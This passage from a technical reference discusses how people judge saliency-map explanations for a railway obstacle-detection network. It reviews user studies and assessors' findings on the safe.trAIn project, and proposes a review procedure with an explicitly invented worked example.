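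They also paid little attention to what people were doing. In Experiment 1, about 15 percent of the written explanations mentioned the distance to the train and 14 percent mentioned that someone was on the track. Fewer than 2 percent mentioned that someone was approaching or leaving the track, and fewer than 1 percent mentioned what a person might do next. According to earlier work that Müller cites, train drivers also consider body language, intentions and whether people have noticed the train.

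The sequences may exaggerate the effect of position. Sequences with large groups often showed people in danger, for example crossing the tracks. Small and partly hidden people also tended to be further away. Müller could not fully separate these influences with only 48 sequences. But position had a large effect in all three experiments, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Do people recognise a good reason?

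The red ellipses showed what the AI had detected but didn't explain why. Two further experiments used concept-based explanations, which show people example images that supposedly activate the network in a similar way. In the review, all six publications that combined such explanations with saliency maps reported better results than with ordinary saliency maps. But researchers often design such comparisons to demonstrate their own method, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

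Both experiments again used a simulated AI, which classified whole scenes as dangerous or not dangerous rather than detecting people. This is a harder test of explanations because danger depends on the relation between a person and the track, which no single patch of the image can show.

In the first, reported in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025), 33 participants judged 60 decisions by the AI. Each decision came with a heatmap of the relevant people and five image snippets labelled "This is what the AI has seen". Participants first decided whether the AI's answer was correct. They then rated its performance from 0 to 100, named the concept in the snippets and explained their rating.

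Müller varied how well the snippets matched the image. The examples below are for an image of someone walking on the track.

| Type of explanation | What the snippets show | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on the track | 62.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on the track | 56.6 |
| Generalisation | People doing various things on the track | 54.8 |
| Wrong relation | People walking on, beside, across or away from the track | 39.9 |
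| Irrelevant | People in blue jeans, for instance | 31.9 |

Participants noticed when the relation to the track was wrong and lowered their ratings considerably. This is encouraging because that relation largely determines the danger. More than 87 percent of their labels for the first four types mentioned this relation.

Müller had also expected participants to value generalisation. An AI that groups walking, standing and kneeling people as "on the track" may cope better with a new posture. But participants preferred precise matches, and their ratings for generalisations did not differ significantly from those for a consistently wrong action. They may have thought the AI was meant to find the most similar images, in which case any variety would look like a fault.

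The AI's answer affected the ratings as much as its reasons did. Participants gave an average of 44.3 points when they agreed with the AI that a scene was dangerous but the snippets were irrelevant, and 40.7 when they disagreed but the snippets matched precisely.

The instructions let participants decide how to combine the answer and the explanation, so this was not a misunderstanding. But it makes a combined score unsuitable for finding detectors that give the right answer for the wrong reasons.

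### Do people object when an AI uses the background?

In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) tested this kind of false cue directly. Their 59 participants rated 128 decisions, again about whether people near a track were in danger. Each decision came with five complete images instead of snippets.

The researchers varied the person's distance from the track, the direction the person faced, their action and the background. All five images matched the original in each feature the AI had supposedly used, while only two or three matched it in each of the other features. For an ideal AI, the images would therefore have the same distance and direction but different backgrounds.

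| Feature | Rating when all images match | Rating when images vary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the track | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 (not significant) |

Participants rated the AI higher when it used relevant features, most strongly for distance. On average, they did not lower their ratings when the background stayed the same, although they should have, because an unchanged background meant that the AI had used it.

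For 40 of the 59 participants, the ratings for matching and varied backgrounds differed by less than five points. Fourteen preferred matching backgrounds and five preferred varied ones, so the average is not the result of two equally strong groups with opposite preferences cancelling out. Yet the instruction video had warned everyone that the images could be too similar, and that such an AI might then fail to recognise other scenes.

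Participants even preferred a matching background in some combinations of features, notably when the action matched but the person's distance from the track varied. A network that has learned to recognise a place instead of a person's position would produce a similar pattern. The evidence for this preference is weaker than the evidence for the main result because it comes from interactions between three or four features, and some of those interactions were only just statistically significant.

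Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have asked whether a feature matters for danger instead of whether the AI should use it. This resembles the explanation for the audits. It would account for why participants ignored the background, which does not matter for danger. Their approach would be sensible for judging a scene, but it would not work well for finding faults in a network.

The fault would be harder to see in practice. The experiment repeated one background exactly, whereas a real method might show five different places that are all rural or all sunny. A reviewer would have to notice the similarity and then realise it is undesirable.

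A repeated background can also be a false alarm. If 80 percent of the available images come from one site, five randomly chosen images will all show it about a third of the time:

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

If 10 percent of a dataset's images come from one site, the chance that five randomly chosen images all come from it is one in 100,000. Five images from the same site can therefore be strong evidence of a false cue, but they are unremarkable if most of the dataset comes from that site. All of RailGoerl24 comes from one test centre, so a reviewer could learn little from a repeated background in its images without knowing how varied the rest of the collection is.

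### Would assessors do better?

The railway experiments all drew their participants from a university pool, for course credit or 10 euros an hour, and did not test assessors. Müller expects experts to give quite different ratings from these participants, and to differ among themselves. AI experts might pay more attention to what the detector was designed to do, while railway experts might weight danger even more strongly than the lay participants did.

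Training may not remove such tendencies. The review contains little evidence on expertise, and that evidence does not suggest that experts generally get more from saliency maps. AI experts gained no more than lay people in a simple classification task. Doctors usually did not classify medical images better with the maps, nor did specialists looking for mines in sonar images. More experienced radiologists benefited from finer maps and less experienced ones from ordinary heatmap colours, so the same display may not suit every reviewer.

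The material in the experiments was also much cleaner than a real detector's output. The ellipses covered people neatly and showed no confidence values. The on-screen text described them as what the AI had "attended to", although they marked detected people. The audits therefore did not test how people interpret a real saliency map. A Grad-CAM or D-RISE map might cover half a platform or highlight the ballast, and Müller did not test how such errors would change the ratings.

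The short sequences also made mistakes easy to find. Participants could compare the original and highlighted images side by side, at their own pace, and they knew that the AI was supposed to detect everyone. An auditor who has to look through thousands of images may overlook a person the AI missed, and the experiments did not measure how often this would happen.

Footage from an approaching train may also look different. Tagiew and colleagues never filmed the train moving towards the actors, so any approach scenes from RailGoerl24 would have to be played in reverse, which would make people appear to move backwards.

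Assessors also normally work from written requirements and test reports, and can ask the manufacturer for more evidence, rather than giving a rating on a slider. The requirements could prevent the problem with danger if they specify which people count as missed. None of this would automatically prevent the problem with the background, because most participants did not lower their ratings even after a warning about overly similar images.

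## How should engineers and assessors review saliency outputs?

Reviewers should use saliency maps to find possible faults, then test each one by altering the image. They should not use a map to excuse a missed obstacle. The safe.trAIn project emphasized its saliency maps, but the inspection companies that assessed its safety case were not convinced by them.

### What the assessors found

TÜV Rheinland led the project's work on requirements for the safety case and later examined the partners' example safety case. It therefore judged the result partly against requirements it had helped to set. Röhrig (2025), in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht (gem. Nr 8.2 NKBF 98) Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, reports that the examination started late. Missing test data had delayed the whole project, so the final safety case was not ready until near the end.

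Röhrig considers Regulation 402/2013, EN 50126 and EN 50129 applicable without changes to the functions of the whole train. Röhrig and Walter (2025), in the summary sheet for the same report, write more cautiously that the two EN standards apply if engineers extend or interpret them for the situation.

Röhrig also cites the software standard EN 50716. One of its tables marks AI and machine learning as "not recommended" for every safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, including the SIL 2 that safe.trAIn assigned to its detector. A manufacturer that uses machine learning anyway has to justify this for the particular application, and would also fail to meet many of the standard's other requirements for activities and documents.

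According to Röhrig, engineers have to find a network's systematic errors through targeted tests, because they can neither prevent them nor find them by analysis as they would in conventional software. The safety case therefore depends more on testing, but tests never cover every situation. Röhrig doubts that the failure rate measured in the project would hold in service, because the tests were limited and possibly unrepresentative.

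Röhrig found several arguments in the safety case unconvincing, possibly because the project lacked resources and data. One concerned the evaluation of saliency maps, which depends heavily on subjective interpretation. Others concerned the choice of acceptance criteria and thresholds, and the extent of the tests. The individual AI components were not explainable enough, and it was unclear whether combining them improved the system's overall performance.

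A network's behaviour comes from example data and training software, so a fault in that software can end up in the detector, where it is hard to notice. Röhrig and TÜV NORD Systems' *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* both report that the project did not examine whether its tools were qualified. Röhrig and Walter's summary instead describes some of the tools for testing the AI as insufficiently qualified, but the fuller report is probably more reliable. Software that computes saliency maps also needs to be checked because, although it cannot change the detector, a bug in it could hide a fault.

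Röhrig and Walter conclude that the system detected obstacles too poorly for its intended use. TÜV NORD Systems adds that it did not reach the required range of 600 m. Even with that range, a train braking at 0.7 m/s² could stop in time only if it were travelling at about 104 km/h or less.

### Why the developers' account differs

| Subject | Meller and colleagues, Siemens Mobility | Röhrig, TÜV Rheinland |
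|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | They play a decisive role in the safety argument | Their evaluation depends heavily on subjective interpretation |
| Explainability | Engineers can show a sufficient understanding of why the system behaves as it does | The AI components have weaknesses |
| Dissimilar paths | A main principle of the architecture | The project considered them but did not put them into practice |
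| Technical result | The partners successfully validated their concepts in realistic test scenarios | The system does not yet detect obstacles well enough |
| General method | Plausible, according to the TÜV assessment | Promising, but needs fuller and more precise application |

The developers and assessors largely agree on the general method, but the developers often describe its potential, while the assessors describe what the project achieved with it. For instance, Meller and colleagues consider it unrealistic to explain the whole system. They want a reasonable degree of explainability for each component and write that techniques such as saliency maps can provide it. However, the weaknesses Röhrig found suggest that the project did not achieve that degree of explainability.

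The Siemens overlap metric is meant to replace personal impressions with a number, but someone still has to choose its threshold and decide what score is good enough. Röhrig also found the project's choice of criteria and thresholds unconvincing, so the subjective judgement probably still happens, but at an earlier step.

The two accounts of the dissimilar paths are also hard to reconcile. Meller and colleagues describe a prototype with several detectors and a working fusion stage. Röhrig may mean that nobody turned these parts into a redundant system and showed that it was safer. Either way, a manufacturer could not yet take credit for the redundancy.

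The sources also differ over the safety target. Meller and colleagues say the ATO-Risk study confirmed SIL 2. TÜV Rheinland was a partner in that study, yet Röhrig writes that the study's risk analysis did not fully apply to safe.trAIn. Part of ATO-Risk's reasoning about barriers relies on periodic inspections, which can find a broken part but are poorly suited to finding a neural network's systematic errors.

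In the final report of the standards institute DIN, Reinel, Beier and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim, that the project created the prerequisites for using driverless regional trains. This is hard to reconcile with a detector that performed too poorly for its intended use. The assessors are more reliable on this point because they had less reason to present the prototype as a success.

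### Why the review needs written rules

Both TÜV companies conclude that assessing a learned system involves less checking against rules and more expert judgement. They sell expert judgement and so have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it also follows from the lack of established rules, which Meller and colleagues confirm. If two assessors can draw opposite conclusions from the same saliency map, a manufacturer cannot know in advance what evidence will be enough.

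Under EN 50129, Section 2 of the technical safety report shows that the system works correctly. The safe.trAIn project added a "Section 2½" to its safety case to cover the uncertainties of learned components. This section deals especially with dangerous failures that engineers found in tests but could not correct, often because retraining might have caused new faults elsewhere. A missed obstacle that reviewers have examined but cannot explain belongs there.

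### Who should review what

Railway software projects distinguish three roles besides the assessor. The developer builds the system, the verifier checks that the result of each step meets its requirements, and the validator checks that the finished system suits its intended use. The table is a proposal for dividing the review of saliency maps among all four.

| Role | Task | What they should receive |
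|---|---|---|
| Developer | Look for false cues during development and correct the detector | Development images and their maps; test images only after the test |
| Verifier | Check that the maps come from the stated network and settings, recompute some of them and test the method | The network, the explanation software, its settings and the raw maps |
| Validator | Fix the criteria and the sample, organise the ratings and decide what the findings mean in operation | Test recordings, labels, the result of every encounter and the raw maps |
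| Assessor | Judge whether the review supports the claim, and choose further cases to examine | The complete evidence, including disagreements and unexplained cases |

In a small project, one person may have to do two of these jobs. But the people who trained the network should not choose or rate the maps used as evidence, because they know which examples look good and have an interest in the result.

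The assessor should also be able to request saliency maps for images that the manufacturer did not select. Otherwise the assessor can judge only the examples that the manufacturer chose.

### What the evidence package should contain

| Item | Content | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model and data versions | A checksum of the network's parameters, which changes if any parameter does, and the versions of the training and test data | The maps may come from an older network |
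| Method and settings | The box and score explained, the layer or masks used, the baseline image, the random seed and any threshold | The team may have tried many settings and kept the most flattering |
| Selection rule | How the team chose the images, with the date it fixed the rule | The examples may be hand-picked |
| Raw maps | The values before colouring, with their minimum and maximum | A weak map may look like a strong one |
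| Labels | The outline of each person, the annotators' instructions and any later corrections | Nobody can recalculate the overlap or recognise a labelling error |
| Unexplained cases | Blank or contradictory maps, and cases on which the reviewers disagreed | The assessor sees only the cases that worked |

Manufacturers can collect much of this automatically. In safe.trAIn, a Siemens database called ai.store held the sensor data, labels, networks and software, and a tool called nLoop produced validation reports from the metrics. Meller and colleagues report that the software also updated the affected parts of the safety case when the network changed. Such software can also recompute saliency maps after a change, but reviewers have to rate the new maps because their earlier ratings apply only to the maps they saw.

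Reviewers should also attach each result to the claim it supports. Otto von Guericke Universität Magdeburg's *safe.trAIn Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug* reports that the team placed its metrics in the project's goal tree to make their contribution traceable. A saliency review belongs under a narrow goal such as "the detector does not depend on the surroundings", because placing it directly under "the detector is reliable enough" would be misleading.

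### A review from start to finish

The procedure below was written for this reference and draws on the evidence about saliency methods and human reviewers. It is not a standard and has not been tested as a whole. The case and all its results are invented.

A train approaches a station at 60 km/h. The end of the platform roof casts a sharp shadow across the rails, and a person in dark clothes is lying along the shadow's edge. The train needs about 200 m to stop, so the test plan requires the detector to find the person by that distance. The detector first marks them at 90 m, so even if the train brakes immediately, it will hit them at about 44 km/h.

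The test has 628 independent encounters and allows two misses. This is the third miss, so the detector has failed the test. The purpose of the review is to find out why.

1. The validator writes down the review criteria before anyone sees a saliency map. They specify which images to examine, what the reviewers must answer, and which findings require a further test. The main question is "Does anything outside the person's outline clearly influence the result?" Reviewers can answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell".

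**2. Check the method on this detector.** The team has chosen D-RISE, which works by masking random parts of the image. The verifier first runs the randomisation and deletion tests, then makes each map twice with different random masks. If two maps of the same image differ as much as maps of different images do, the patterns are mostly noise and the team needs more masks or another method.

The masks also have to suit the size of the person. With the 10° lens, someone lying across the track 200 m away is about 194 pixels wide and 34 high. The usual masks, with cells 250 pixels wide, would usually hide or show the whole body at once. The verifier therefore adds a second map with much finer masks around the person and keeps the coarse map to check the rest of the image.

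**3. Draw the sample.** The reviewers examine all three misses and 59 randomly chosen detections, each from a different encounter. They always use the image taken at the distance by which the detector had to find the person. If a problem affects 5 percent of detections, a sample of 59 has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one example:

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95%

The reviewers look at detections as well as misses so that they can compare the two. If they looked only at misses, they might blame a shadow for a miss without noticing that the detector finds obstacles despite similar shadows elsewhere.

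**4. Two people rate all 62 cases without talking to each other.** At first they do not see whether the detector found the person, because people tend to judge an explanation by the AI's answer. Every map explains the labelled box, for both misses and detections, so the raters cannot infer the result from the choice of box.

Suppose the first reviewer answers yes in 10 cases and the second in 12, with 7 cases in common, and both answer no in all the others. They agree in 54 of the 62 cases, or 87 percent. But they would agree in about 71 percent by chance, because both usually answer no. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

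κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.87 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.56, the answers still depend considerably on the reviewer. Reporting kappa gives the assessor a measure of the subjectivity that Röhrig criticised. The two reviewers keep their original ratings, and a third person examines the eight disputed cases.

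The missed person is one of these cases. The raw map has a value of about 0.050 on ordinary ballast, 0.085 on the person's head and shoulders, and 0.031 along the edge of the shadow. In D-RISE, a value below the background level means that the detector came closer to finding the person when that area was hidden, so the shadow may have suppressed the detection. The second reviewer overlooked this because the coloured map shows the shadow in only a slightly darker blue than the ballast. A metric that keeps only the highest values would have discarded the low values at the shadow.

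**5. The validator tests the suspicion** by having the image altered in several ways and running the detector on each version. A detection counts if its confidence is at least 0.50.

| Version of the image | Confidence that a person is there |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.12 |
| Shadow moved 2 m away from the person | 0.61 |
| Shadow unchanged, an equally large patch of ballast edited elsewhere | 0.13 |
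| Shadow unchanged, clothes made lighter | 0.24 |
| Shadow moved, person removed | 0.02 |

Moving the shadow is enough to make the detector find the person. The third row suggests that the editing alone did not cause this, and the last row shows that the detector does not detect traces of the editing as a person. Lighter clothes help a little, so low contrast may partly explain the missed detection.

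This explains only one image, so the team checks whether the problem is more general by adding a similar shadow to images of 20 other people lying down and 20 people standing, all of whom the detector had found. With the shadow, it misses 14 of those lying down but only 2 of those standing. The weakness seems to be the combination of posture and shadow. The team still needs real recordings to confirm this, since the network may respond differently to artificial shadows.

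**6. Record the consequence.** The validator records what the team will do about each finding and why.

| Consequence | When it is appropriate | What it would mean here |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The fault is general and the team can obtain suitable images | Add people lying near shadows, then repeat the whole test with new encounters |
| Narrower operational design domain (ODD) | The operator can avoid or limit the condition | Limit the speed past platforms to 40 km/h, if further tests confirm detection at 90 m |
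| New test | The cause is plausible but the team does not know how common the problem is | Record more people lying near real shadows |
| No action | Altering the suspected cue makes no difference, or the finding does not affect the claim | Not justified |

The team decides to retrain the network and add the new test. The images used in this review are now development data, so they cannot count as independent evidence for the next version.

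The other two misses go into the same record. In one, a mast hides half of the person, and the detector finds them once the team removes the mast from the image. In the other, the map is blank and none of the alterations makes the detector find the person, so the team records the miss as unexplained. If retraining does not correct it, this miss belongs in Section 2½ with an estimate of how often such cases may occur.

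### Why a good explanation does not cancel a miss

The developers may be tempted to argue that the miss should no longer count because they now understand the shadow problem. Excluding it would leave two misses, and the detector would pass.

But understanding the cause does not make the miss less likely to happen again, and the platform roof will cast its shadow on every sunny afternoon. With three misses in 628 encounters, the true miss rate could be as high as about 1.2 percent at 95 percent confidence, which is above the target. Letting the team excuse one miss would also weaken the test, because a detector that misses exactly 1 percent of obstacles has a 5 percent chance of producing no more than two misses but a 13 percent chance of no more than three.

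A manufacturer could object that the five pillars of the safe.trAIn strategy are supposed to compensate for each other's weaknesses. This is reasonable when one kind of evidence covers something another cannot. For example, if the tests contain no snow, evidence that the detector responds to the human figure may give some support for its use in snow. Such evidence does not help when the tests covered a situation and the detector failed.

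The team may correct a labelling error, for instance if an object labelled as a person was a sack. But it should have someone recheck the labels of all the encounters without knowing the detector's results, because checking only the misses can reduce the number of misses but never increase it.

A strange saliency map does not prove that a detector is bad. If a detector has passed its performance test but the map highlights the platform, reviewers should alter the platform in the image and see whether the detector's result changes. If it does not, the map may be misleading.

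### What an assessor may reject

The assessor cannot make the manufacturer change the detector, but can report that the evidence does not support a claim. An assessor would have good grounds to reject saliency evidence in these cases:

- The manufacturer cannot show which network produced the maps.
- The team selected the images or set the criteria after seeing the results.
- Nobody tested the explanation method on this detector.
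- The package contains only coloured pictures, or only maps of successful detections.
- The conclusion rests on one person's impression, or the report leaves out disagreements.
- The team has removed misses from the count because it can explain them.
- The team concludes from the maps that the detector meets the 1 percent target.

Some of these faults are easy to repair. If the raw maps are missing, the manufacturer can recompute them, provided it has kept the network and settings. If the team chose its criteria after seeing the maps, it needs new images and a new review.

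An assessor should not reject a safety case because it contains no saliency maps, since no railway rule requires them. If the manufacturer claims only a certain miss rate within a well-tested ODD, performance tests may be better evidence than saliency maps. But if the manufacturer claims that the detector finds people for the right reasons, it has to provide evidence of those reasons. Without that evidence, the assessor can reject the claim even if the detector has passed every performance test.
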